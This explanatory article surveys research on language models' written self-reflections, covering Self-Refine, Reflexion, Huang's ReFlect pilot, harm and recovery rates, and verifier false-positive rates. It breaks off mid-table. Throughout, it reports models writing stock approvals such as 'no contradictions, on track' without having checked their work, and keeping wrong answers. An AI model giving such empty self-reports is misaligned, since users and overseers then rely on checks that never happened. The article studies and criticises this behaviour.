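# Why language models' written self-reflections are often boilerplate, and when they correct errors

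## What a reflection prompt asks a language model to do

A large language model is a program that continues text. A reflection prompt is an instruction to the model to review its own output or progress in words. Developers add these prompts to long tasks, such as fixing a bug across several files or analysing a company's accounts, hoping the model will catch its mistakes before later steps build on them. The passage the model writes in reply is called a reflection block.

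Some reflection blocks lead to repairs, but many resemble one that Huang (2026) reports in *ReFlect*, which recurred almost word for word across tasks. In five short lines, the model says that it has computed the intermediate result, that nothing contradicts the earlier steps, that no assumption lacks support, that the work is on track, and that it should continue.

Those lines would fit a sound solution and a flawed one equally well. Huang also gives a hypothetical example of what they lack. An agent (a model that works through a task by taking actions) misreads a table in round 5, writes down that revenue grew 15% over the year, and bases the next five rounds of analysis on that number. In a useful reflection, the agent would write that the 15% figure from round 5 does not match the table, so it should recompute the figure and redo the conclusions that depend on it. This reflection identifies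 a specific step, a reason to doubt it, and what to do next.

The useful version carries a corrective signal, which is information that depends on whether the work is wrong and helps to repair it. The five-line version is a boilerplate reflection, made up of stock approving phrases that name no specific problem and change nothing. Huang classified 90 of 100 audited blocks as boilerplate.

### More text from the same process

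A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, including the instructions, the problem and whatever it has already written. It then picks a token, appends it and repeats. A reflection prompt adds an instruction to that text, and the model continues in the same way, with no separate mechanism to inspect the work. Huang objects that mid-task review makes the model both think and audit its thinking in a single stream of text.

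In March 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a "think" tool that gives Claude a place to stop and reason partway through a response. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reprinted the tool's definition, which states that it obtains no new information and only appends the thought to the log.

Writing a reflection may improve the final answer. Every later token depends on the reflection, so a correct recalculation in it makes a correct final answer more likely. Checking a finished answer can also be easier than producing one. However, a sentence like "no contradictions found" may not report the result of a search for contradictions, because the model can write it without having searched.

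### Four arrangements

Developers and researchers use the word "reflection" for at least four arrangements, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

A reflection prompt can interrupt the task with a checklist. Huang added one to ReAct, a common pattern in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and sees the result, then repeats. Every three steps, the prompt told the model to check five things: the state of the work, its consistency, its assumptions, its direction and the decision to take next. Anthropic's think tool permits a looser version. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduced a sample prompt that tells Claude to list the specific rules that apply before it acts or replies on the basis of a tool's results. Neither version prevents the model from writing that an assumption looks doubtful and then proceeding as planned.

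Another arrangement waits for a complete answer, asks for a critique and then asks for a rewrite. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave it its best-known form. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $x$ for the task, and $\|$ for joining pieces of text end to end. The procedure starts with a draft, then alternates between feedback and revision:

$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

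$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the draft at round $t$, $fb_t$ is the feedback on it, and each $p$ is the prompt for that stage. The same model $\mathcal{M}$ appears in all three lines, and the revision prompt includes all previous drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. If the feedback on a faulty draft is a boilerplate "all good", the loop therefore stops and returns the draft unchanged.

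Madaan and colleagues tried to prevent empty feedback by putting worked examples of good feedback in the prompt. They wanted comments to be *actionable*, proposing a concrete change likely to improve the output, and *specific*, pointing to the phrases that need changing. In one example, the model has written a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and should be replaced with the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which the rewrite uses. Later experiments often dropped the worked examples. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) kept the sequence of answer, review and new answer, but one of its review prompts amounted to a warning that the answer might be right or wrong, followed by "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." Some protocols skip the written critique. *When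 Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used a two-step version for logic puzzles and word games, in which the model revisits its answer and directly produces a revised one.

Reflection can also happen between attempts. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which an actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection model then reads the attempt and the score and writes a note on what went wrong. The program stores the note and resets the task, and the actor tries again with the note in its prompt. The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt. The program usually keeps one to three notes, because prompts have limited room.

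One example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it found the mug on desk 1, where there was also a lamp. It picked up the mug, moved to desk 2 and twice tried to use a lamp that was not there. After failing, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

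The diagnosis in that note is shaky. The agent took the mug first again on the successful attempt, and the note leaves out the actual mistake, which was trying to use a lamp at a desk that had none. Knowing where the lamp was, which the agent had found out during the failed attempt, seems to have helped. The signal that something had gone wrong also came from outside the note. In ALFWorld, the environment reported whether the task was complete, and one version of the loop used a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the program compared each answer with the correct one and reported success or failure. For programming tasks, the model wrote its own small tests, but an interpreter ran them. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*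 (2026) describes an agent that writes a new plan whenever its score is zero and keeps at most three plans.

The remaining arrangement needs no reflection prompt. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before the final answer, and the models sometimes check their work there. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and formatting, but not reviews of its work. While solving a problem about the solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, an intermediate version of the model had reached a fourth-degree equation by squaring when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the beginning. The word "wait" suddenly became more common during training. Training probably strengthened an existing behavior, since *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found similar phrases in the base model's output before any reinforcement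 learning. Docker, a software company, now tells developers in its documentation that models that reason this way don't need a separate think tool. However, *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that the built-in checking usually leaves the first answer unchanged.

### Where the information comes from

Setups differ in when a model reviews its work and in what it can see while doing so. Huang and colleagues coined the term *intrinsic self-correction* for revision by a model that sees only the task and its own earlier output. *External feedback* is information from outside the model. A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, lists the usual sources, including programs that execute code, search engines, human comments and the correct answers.

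Huang and colleagues showed how much the results of revision can depend on whether the model has to judge its own answers. They tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and it got 75.9% right on its first try. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, the score rose to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, the score after two rounds was 74.7%. The key gave the model no information about how to solve the problems. It determined which answers to keep and which to revise, a judgement that intrinsic self-correction leaves to the model.

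A reflection prompt can also give the model external information in less obvious ways. "Your answer is wrong, try again" contains a fact that the model did not have, and a review prompt can spell out requirements missing from the original question. Huang and colleagues reran a task from the Self-Refine experiments in which a model must write text containing a long list of given concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered it to 75.1. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask that a test of self-correction start from the best first answer the model can give.

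Some cases are hard to classify as intrinsic or external. When an agent works through a checklist just after reading a tool's output, its reflection is not strictly intrinsic, even if the checklist itself adds nothing new. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends checks ranging from a script that blocks the agent from finishing until a test passes to a fresh model that tries to refute the result. The script clearly provides external feedback. A fresh copy of the same model, given no new evidence, provides a second reading of the same work, which seems closer to the critique step of Self-Refine than to a test result.

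### Four outcomes of a revision

Any revision has one of four outcomes: a right answer stays right, a right answer becomes wrong, a wrong answer becomes right, or a wrong answer stays wrong. The overall score rises with each wrong answer corrected and falls with each right answer made wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts all four outcomes for models revising without outside information. The table shows two of the paper's cases, one on GSM8K and one on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The "before" and "after" percentages are calculated from the counts.

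| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy before | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy after | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Share of right answers lost (harm rate) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Share of wrong answers repaired (recovery rate) | 35.0% | 35.0% |

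Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The larger one was also much less likely to spoil a right answer, and yet it lost ground, because it had so many more right answers to spoil. Zhang writes the relation as

$$\Delta = (1 - Acc_0)\times \text{recovery rate} \;-\; Acc_0 \times \text{harm rate}$$

where $Acc_0$ is the accuracy before revision and $\Delta$ is the change. A model that starts at 90% needs a recovery rate nine times its harm rate just to break even. (The 17.4% start is very low for grade-school maths, and Zhang warns that output limits and the way a program extracts answers can alter such counts. The first column is a better illustration of the arithmetic than of how much revision helps.)

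A model that approves everything has a harm rate and a recovery rate of zero. Zhang's data also include a case of this, OLMo-3-7B, which answered the same 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly before and after review. It explicitly chose to keep its answer 869 times, the scoring rule defaulted to keeping it in another 432 cases, and all 786 wrong answers stayed wrong. The unchanged score alone would not have shown this, because equal numbers of repairs and losses would produce the same total.

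"Wrong stays wrong" also covers two events: the model may repeat its answer or replace it with another wrong one. Kang and colleagues count these separately. They call a reflection *confirmatory* when the answer stays the same, right or wrong, and *corrective* only when a wrong answer becomes right. A switch between two wrong answers shows that the reflection affected the model's output, whereas boilerplate by definition has no effect on it.

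Some experiments cannot show whether reflection turns right answers into wrong ones, because the models reflect only on their wrong answers. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and had them reflect on and retry only the ones they got wrong, so scores could not fall. The experimenters showed most of the reflecting agents the correct answer while they wrote their notes, then redacted it from the notes. Every variant scored higher than on the first attempt, including one that was told only that its answer was wrong.

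When a model revises an answer several times, comparing only the first and last versions can miss changes in between. In tests of a method for checking mathematical answers, *BiVerify* (2026) reports 288 problems on which an initially wrong answer became right at some point. On 27 of them, the model later returned to a wrong answer, so a before-and-after count would record them as wrong throughout.

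## How often reflections are boilerplate

In an early test of models reviewing their own work, Madaan and colleagues (2023) ran Self-Refine on seven tasks and saw gains on six. On the seventh, grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong on its first try, so correct answers can't account for that much approval. Even if the 6% of its feedback that wasn't approving had all gone to wrong answers, it would still have approved about three in four wrong answers.

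The phrase "looks good" came from the feedback prompt, even though that prompt also included the words "There is an error in the code above" and asked what the error was. The models had written their solutions as short Python programs, and the prompt told them to go through the code block by block and "check if everything looks good". In the worked example, the first block gets the comment "looks good" and the second contains the mistake. ChatGPT apparently repeated the phrase without going on to find the error, as the example did.

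Madaan and colleagues suspected that a solution with one bad line can look consistent enough to pass. They also read 70 samples by hand, from maths and from a task about speeding up code, and found that most of the feedback identified a problem and suggested a fix. They had picked 35 successes and 35 failures, so the sample doesn't measure how common approval was and need not conflict with the 94% figure.

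A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, had to turn a glowing comment about some food into a very negative one. Its third version instead praised a Las Vegas hotel, in text copied from the examples in its prompt. Its feedback was that the text was already very positive and needed no further changes.

Shinn and colleagues reported another kind of empty reflection. Their Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld but made little progress on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. They tested it on 100 requests and stopped after four rounds because the results weren't improving and the agent wasn't writing helpful reflections after its failures. They thought the task required more varied searches than the agent tried, because shop search engines handle ambiguous wording badly. They didn't report how many reflections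 were unhelpful or quote any of them.

### Where boilerplate begins and ends

The WebShop notes were unhelpful, but the agent wrote them after learning that it had failed, so they probably lacked the stock approval that makes a reflection boilerplate. Many other reflections also fit only part of the definition.

Some boilerplate feedback is criticism rather than approval. Madaan and colleagues sorted the faults in a sample of feedback on chat replies and labelled 30% of the sample "generic". In one example, the feedback scored a reply 1 out of 3 for specificity because the reply was "not specific" and had no details or examples. The same criticism and request for a change could apply to thousands of replies.

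Formulaic approval can also lead to changes in the output. On the task that Vicuna had failed, GPT-4 twice wrote in its feedback that the text was already very negative, then added an instruction to try again and make it even more negative. The food went from "atrocious" to "abysmal" to "revolting". GPT-4 found no fault with the text, but the output changed each time, as the task required.

Even a comment like "Looks good" may carry information about whether a reasoning step is correct. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined the steps that three reasoning models took on AIME, an American maths competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Steps that the models later commented on favorably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps that drew an uncertain comment and 45.6% for steps that drew a negative one. But favorable comments are of limited use for correcting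 errors, because "Looks good" doesn't show how to fix a step, and more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong.

In confirmatory reflection, a model checks its work and finds no error. For example, it may redo a sum and get the same total. This needn't be boilerplate, because the check could have given a different result. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that roughly 85% to 95% of rechecks by one reasoning model confirmed an earlier step. This figure measures how often rechecks confirm a step, not how often they are boilerplate, although the percentages reported for boilerplate are similar.

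Boilerplate approval is hardest to judge when it is correct. If a step is sound, "no contradictions, continue" is the right verdict, and a model that always did sound work could write it every time without harm. A high rate of boilerplate is evidence of failure only if the same phrases also follow faulty work, so studies that count boilerplate need to count errors too.

### The ReFlect pilot

The most detailed count comes from a pilot study that Huang published in May 2026 as the motivation for ReFlect, a system that moves error checking out of the model and into ordinary code. Huang tested two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, on ten problems from each of six domains:

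- AIME
- ProofWriter, which asks for logical deductions from stated rules
- ALFRED, which asks for plans for household tasks
- FinQA, numerical questions about company accounts
- QASPER, questions about scientific papers
- SWE-bench Lite, real bugs in software projects

The two models each attempted all 60 problems three times: once answering directly, once using plain ReAct, and once using ReAct with the five-point checklist. This made 360 runs.

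The checklist didn't help. On AIME, Qwen solved one problem of ten when it answered directly, one with plain ReAct and none with the checklist. Llama solved two, one and none. On ProofWriter, Qwen got three of ten with every method, while Llama got four directly, five with ReAct and four with the checklist. On ALFRED, Qwen's plans included 93% of the required actions with the checklist, against 90% with plain ReAct, and Llama put the actions in the right order 60% of the time, against 50%. Direct answers did better than both. Huang's conclusion that the checklist never beat either alternative in any domain is therefore slightly too strong. But each model tried each method on only ten problems per domain, so differences of one or two problems mean very little.

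Huang then audited 100 of Qwen's reflection blocks. A block counted as substantive if it identified a real issue or led to a change of approach, and as boilerplate if it was a formulaic "no issues, on track, continue". The table below shows block counts calculated from Huang's percentages, with Qwen's score in the same runs in the last column.

| Domain | Blocks | Substantive | Boilerplate | Qwen's score with the checklist |
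|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 20 | 5 (25%) | 14 (70%) | 0% |
| ProofWriter | 20 | 1 (5%) | 19 (95%) | 30% |
| ALFRED | 19 | 0 | 19 (100%) | 93% of actions, 60% in order |
| FinQA | 10 | 0 | 10 (100%) | 0% (doubtful, see below) |
| QASPER | 10 | 0 | 10 (100%) | no pilot score |
| SWE-bench Lite | 21 | 2 (10%) | 18 (86%) | no pilot score |
| All | 100 | 8 (8%) | 90 (90%) | |

Two blocks fell into neither category. The substantive blocks were concentrated in competition maths, where a quarter of the blocks raised a real issue or changed the course of the work, but none of them led to a right answer.

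Course corrections were rarer than substantive blocks. Reflection changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs (95% interval 0.3% to 8.9%) and in none of Llama's 60 (0% to 6.0%). The one change replaced a wrong answer with a different wrong answer, so the checklist fixed no errors in the pilot. If the audit is right that eight blocks were substantive, most of the issues they raised did not change the answer.

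With the checklist, four of Qwen's runs (7%) and 14 of Llama's (23%) also ended in repetition loops, which hardly ever happened with the other two methods. Typically the model reached an answer, wrote a question such as "is this correct?", then restated the answer and repeated the question, sometimes hundreds of times, until it reached the length limit. Even without loops, the checklist made the output 30% to 60% longer. A quarter of Llama's runs hit the length limit and broke off.

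About 85% of Llama's runs contained no proper reflection block, because the model wrote its own short checklists after each observation instead. Huang describes these checklists as identical boilerplate but did not include them in the audit. The 90% figure therefore describes only one model, and for Llama the pilot is closer to a test of whether the model would follow the reflection prompt at all.

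One measurement seems to point the other way. Huang recorded a "contradiction" in 52% of Qwen's checklist runs and 42% of Llama's, compared with 8% to 13% for the other methods, and took this to mean that the checklist made the models detect many more contradictions, even though the answers didn't improve. But Huang doesn't define the marker, and the standard boilerplate block contains the line "No contradictions with earlier steps." A program that searched for the word would count that line as a hit. The audit makes real detection look unlikely, too. Fifty-two percent of Qwen's runs is 31 runs, and eight substantive blocks can't account for more than eight of them. (A pure word search ought to have found even more than 31 if nearly every block used the stock line, so perhaps the wording varied, or the marker was narrower than that.)

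### How much of the approval was mistaken

Qwen wrote an average of 1.7 reflections per run, or about 100 over 60 runs, so Huang's audit probably covers nearly all of them rather than an unusual selection. The sample is still small, though, and because reflections from the same run are likely to resemble each other, the interval Huang gives for the boilerplate rate (82.6% to 94.5%) is too narrow.

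Huang also doesn't report who or what labelled the blocks, or whether a second reader agreed. *Self-Verification Dilemma* used GPT-5 as the labeller and checked its labels against human judgements. Disagreement could easily matter for Huang's eight substantive blocks, where the labeller had to decide whether an issue was "genuine", but it probably wouldn't matter much for blocks that repeat the five stock lines.

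The bigger gap is that Huang doesn't separate blocks that followed sound work from blocks that followed errors, though the scores allow a partial reconstruction. On AIME, Qwen got all ten problems wrong, so all 14 boilerplate blocks there came from failed runs. On ProofWriter, it got seven wrong and wrote only one substantive block, so at least six of the seven failed runs had no substantive reflection.

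On FinQA, 100% of the reflections were boilerplate and the score was zero, but the zero is doubtful. Answering directly, Qwen scored 10% on the pilot's ten FinQA problems but 82% in Huang's later experiments, on a set of 50 that included those ten. Llama went from 10% to 78%. Huang mentions rescoring the FinQA answers at some point, and a fault in the original scoring is the most likely explanation for such large jumps. If so, many of the FinQA answers that Qwen approved may have been right.

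Whether it was reasonable to approve Qwen's plans on ALFRED depends on how the plans are scored. By the pilot's measure, they contained 93% of the right actions, so approving them was often reasonable. The later experiments used a stricter measure that scored whole action sequences. Qwen's direct answers scored below 2% on it, although in the pilot they had contained every required action.

Even the AIME result is ambiguous, because a run that ended in a wrong answer may still have been correct when the model wrote "on track". Resolving this would require finding the first error in each run and looking only at the reflections after it. The AIME and ProofWriter runs make it very likely that Qwen often approved faulty work, but they don't establish a rate.

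### What the extra text costs

Huang's later experiments compared the cost of several methods on 300 problems from the same six domains. The figures are averages over three runs, pooled across the two models, with the corrected FinQA scoring.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Cost per 100 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2,001 | 26.9% | $0.66 |
| ReAct | 4,087 | 26.5% | $1.37 |
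| Self-Refine, 3 rounds | 8,361 | 27.2% | $2.74 |
| Reflexion, 3 attempts | 32,062 | 27.8% | $10.26 |

Self-Refine used about four times as many tokens as a direct answer and gained 0.3 points, while Reflexion used 16 times as many and gained 0.9. We can't tell from the table whether boilerplate kept these gains small, because the methods differ from the mid-task checklist and Huang didn't audit what the models wrote under them.

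Huang also counted how often, among the problems that a method got wrong, all three runs gave the same wrong answer. For direct answers the share was about 21% on both models, and for Self-Refine it was similar, at 21.0% on Llama and 19.8% on Qwen. One would expect this if the feedback left most answers unchanged, although other explanations are possible. For Reflexion, the share was only 8.7% on Llama and 10.8% on Qwen. Its answers varied much more from run to run, but its accuracy was hardly ever higher. This looks more like changing answers without a reliable way to improve them than like empty approval.

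One sixth of the problems in the comparison come from SWE-bench Lite, where all four methods scored zero because the models wrote prose instead of a patch in the format the scorer required. Better reflection on the bug itself would not have raised those scores. The size of Reflexion's advantage also depends on the scoring. Under the original scoring, in single runs, Reflexion scored 19.2% and direct answers scored 15.0%.

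### The verifier comparison

Huang also reports that language models accept a wrong answer as correct in at least 76% of cases. If this figure held up, it would be stronger evidence than the audit, because it concerns errors directly. The figure comes from separate experiments on the 300 problems, in which a checking stage marked an answer as correct or incorrect, and a reflection stage could then try to improve it.

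Huang tried nine kinds of check. In the simplest, the model judged the answer in words. Others ran code, applied fixed rules about format, combined several checks, or passed the problem and the answer to a different model, GPT-4o-mini. The "false-positive rate" was between 76% and 98% for all nine, and overall accuracy stayed between 17% and 22%. Huang concludes that verification itself is difficult, whatever the method.

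The trouble starts with the definition. Huang defines the rate as the fraction of problems where the check approved an answer that was wrong. That could be a fraction of all problems, of the wrong answers, or of the approved answers, and the three can differ a great deal. The abstract implies the share of wrong answers that passed. The numbers fit better with the share of approved answers that were wrong, and that share depends heavily on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the answers are right, and the check approves right answers with probability $p_R$ and wrong ones with probability $p_W$. Then

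$$\text{share of approved answers that are wrong} = \frac{(1-a)\,p_W}{(1-a)\,p_W + a\,p_R}$$

A check that approves everything has $p_W = p_R = 1$, so the share of approved answers that are wrong is $1-a$, or about 80% when accuracy is around 20%. At that accuracy, a much better check, which approved every right answer and rejected half of the wrong ones, would still leave the share at 67%. If the model were right 80% of the time, the share with the same check would be 11%.

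Shinn and colleagues measured this share for the tests that their Reflexion agent wrote for its own programs. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% were. The model's starting accuracy was about 80% on both sets, so if the tests had approved every program, roughly 20% of the approved programs would have been wrong. The HumanEval tests were therefore very informative, but the MBPP tests were barely informative, even though 16.3% is low compared with Huang's figures.

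Huang's rates are weaker evidence that the checks were close to useless than the same reasoning would suggest. Most of them lie near or above the roughly 80% that blind approval would produce, but a check with access to the correct answers also had a false-positive rate of 87% on both models. That check, which Huang calls an upper-bound reference, should hardly ever approve a wrong answer. Its accuracy was 17.2% on Llama and 19.2% on Qwen, below the 19.3% and 21.7% of the check in which the model simply judged the answer in words.

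Poor judgement about answers didn't produce the 87%. The scoring probably explains part of it, because Huang counted every answer that scored less than full marks as wrong. QASPER awards partial credit for overlapping words, so approving a good answer in slightly different words would count as a false approval. All the SWE-bench answers counted as wrong because of their format. These problems affect every row of the comparison, including the one with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, which Huang uses to argue that the failures don't come from a model having the same blind spots when it checks its own answers. The 76% floor is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often models approve their own errors.

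When the reflection stage in these experiments ran at least 50 times in a setting, the final answer was right in only 11% to 16% of cases. The rates were higher in two other settings on Llama, but the stage ran only nine times in each, giving four right answers (44%) in one and two (22%) in the other. The generally low success after a rejected answer suggests that errors were hard to fix even when the model received a signal that something was wrong, though the same reservations about scoring apply.

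### Newer models

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026) tested ten newer agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. After reaching a complete solution, the agents tried to verify it 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, there was one in 92.7% of cases.

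Checks that accurate can't be boilerplate, at least when they report a problem. But many wrong solutions still passed, and when a check correctly found an error, the agents fixed it only about half the time, with individual models ranging from 24% to 76%. It's unclear how much of the contrast with the pilot comes from better models, because an agent at a terminal can also run its work and read the result, while the pilot's checklist mostly gave Qwen and Llama their own text to look at.

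## What would make a reflection corrective

The agents on TerminalBench were usually right when they reported an error, yet they fixed only about half of the errors they found. An agent can recognize an error without being able to repair it, so a corrective signal has to help with both.

### When a verdict carries information

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. An indiscriminate checker writes "no issues" for 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A discerning checker writes it for 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

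| | Indiscriminate checker | Discerning checker |
|---|---|---|
| "No issues" on right answers | 54 | 57 |
| "No issues" on wrong answers | 36 | 12 |
| Objections to right answers | 6 | 3 |
| Objections to wrong answers | 4 | 28 |
| Chance of an error after "no issues" | 36/90 = 40% | 12/69 = 17% |
| Chance of an error after an objection | 4/10 = 40% | 28/31 = 90% |

A checker's verdict is informative only if the checker gives it at different rates for right and wrong work. Before seeing a verdict, a reader would put the chance of an error at 40%. The indiscriminate checker's approvals and objections both leave that estimate unchanged. The discerning checker's approval lowers it to 17%, and its objection raises it to 90%.

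Both checkers use the same words, so a reader can't tell from a single "no issues" whether it is informative. A high approval rate doesn't show this either. If only five of the 100 answers were wrong, the discerning checker would approve about 92 of the 100, more than the indiscriminate one. The ReFlect audit counted stock phrases without separating sound work from faulty work, so it doesn't provide the two rates the test needs.

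*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) scores a checker by taking the share of its approved answers that are right and subtracting the share of all answers that are right. The indiscriminate checker scores 60% − 60% = 0, and the discerning one scores 83% − 60% = 23 percentage points. The score estimates how much accuracy would rise if a model kept writing new answers until the checker approved one. Across nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers, and the better problem-solvers gained no more from self-checking than the others.

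Some models' verdicts on their own answers fail the test outright. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) had 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, choose whether to keep or withdraw answers they had just given, and correlated the choices with correctness over 524 items. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model kept every right answer and withdrew every wrong one, and 0 would mean that its choices were unrelated to correctness. The average for 16 of the models was 0.18, which is weak, though 14 of the 16 correlations were statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.001. Qwen 80B Think scored 0.047 and kept 97.4% of its wrong answers.

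DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.80 because it tended to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones. This is the most informative of the 20 results, because a reader who knew the pattern could reverse each verdict. R1 may have misunderstood the question, since for 37% of its right answers it withdrew the answer and also bet that it was correct.

Cacioli also reports a large gap between the 16 models and the other four, but part of that gap comes from how the models were grouped. Three of the four went into the low group because they withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones, which makes the correlation negative by definition. The figures for individual models don't have this problem.

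### When revision pays

A verdict has no effect on accuracy until the model acts on it. With $p$ for the starting accuracy, $c$ for the share of wrong answers repaired and $d$ for the share of right answers spoiled, Zhang's formula for the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - p\,d$$

so revision helps only if

$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side rises steeply with accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that it is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, a model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every error.

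An informative checker can therefore still lower accuracy. Suppose a model revises only the answers that the discerning checker objects to, and in doing so corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils all of the right ones. Then $c = 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ and $d = 0.05$. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, the change is $0.4 \times 0.35 - 0.6 \times 0.05$, a gain of 11 points. If it starts at 95%, the change is $0.05 \times 0.35 - 0.95 \times 0.05$, a loss of 3 points. The break-even accuracy is $c/(c+d)$, here 87.5%.

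Real models show the same pattern. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both rates for 11 models by asking each question again after the model had answered. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B spoiled 8.3% of its right answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it started above its break-even point of about 88%.

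The same researchers went on to study repeated revision in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). If $c$ and $d$ stay constant from round to round, the accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t = p_\infty - (1-c-d)^t\,(p_\infty - p_0), \qquad p_\infty = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

Accuracy approaches $p_\infty$ from any starting point, and $p_\infty$ is also the break-even accuracy. In tests of up to five rounds, the measured curves stayed close to the predicted ones. The researchers call $p_\infty$ an upper bound, but it is one only for models that start below it. In the worked example, a model that starts at 95% falls to 92% after one round and continues towards 87.5%.

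*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in setting up a problem or in its logic, which a second look is less likely to fix. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. If stronger models' errors are generally harder to fix, $c$ falls as the break-even requirement rises. But in Yang and colleagues' measurements, Llama3-70B, which started at 90.7% on GSM8K, repaired 48.1% of its errors, a slightly higher share than the much weaker Llama3-8B did.

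Many experiments report only the accuracy before and after, which leaves $c$ and $d$ unknown. In the 2023 study that introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction", GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of revision. Reitich shows that these totals reveal little, since GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and made eight right ones wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right ones wrong. When the experimenters used the answer key to leave right answers alone, the score rose to 195. Because no right answer could be lost that time, GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four wrong ones.

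### People and models on the same revision task

None of these figures shows whether a better reviser could have done more with the same material. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared models with people. Each person or model first answered from the task alone, then saw the task again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. People could see their own answer, another person's or a model's, and models could see their own, another model's or a person's.

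In the first of three tasks, the annotator guessed the rating from 1 to 10 that went with each of 908 film reviews. The second had 250 questions about the order of events in a passage. The third had 709 questions from MalAlgoQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. Tao and colleagues describe this third task as mathematical reasoning, but in their prompt they supply a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and ask which of four explanations best supports it. This tests whether a reader can follow someone else's mathematics more than whether they can solve the problem.

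The annotators were non-experts in India, about 10 to 15 for each task. The table shows results before and after each annotator revised their own answers, with the relative change in brackets. A plus sign always means an improvement.

| | Film ratings (mean squared error, lower is better) | Maths explanations (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 (+17.8%) | 83.0% → 88.0% (+6.0%) | 38.2% → 40.0% (+4.7%) |
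| Mistral-Large | 1.764 → 1.855 (−5.1%) | 75.0% → 74.3% (−1.0%) | 45.6% → 46.4% (+1.8%) |
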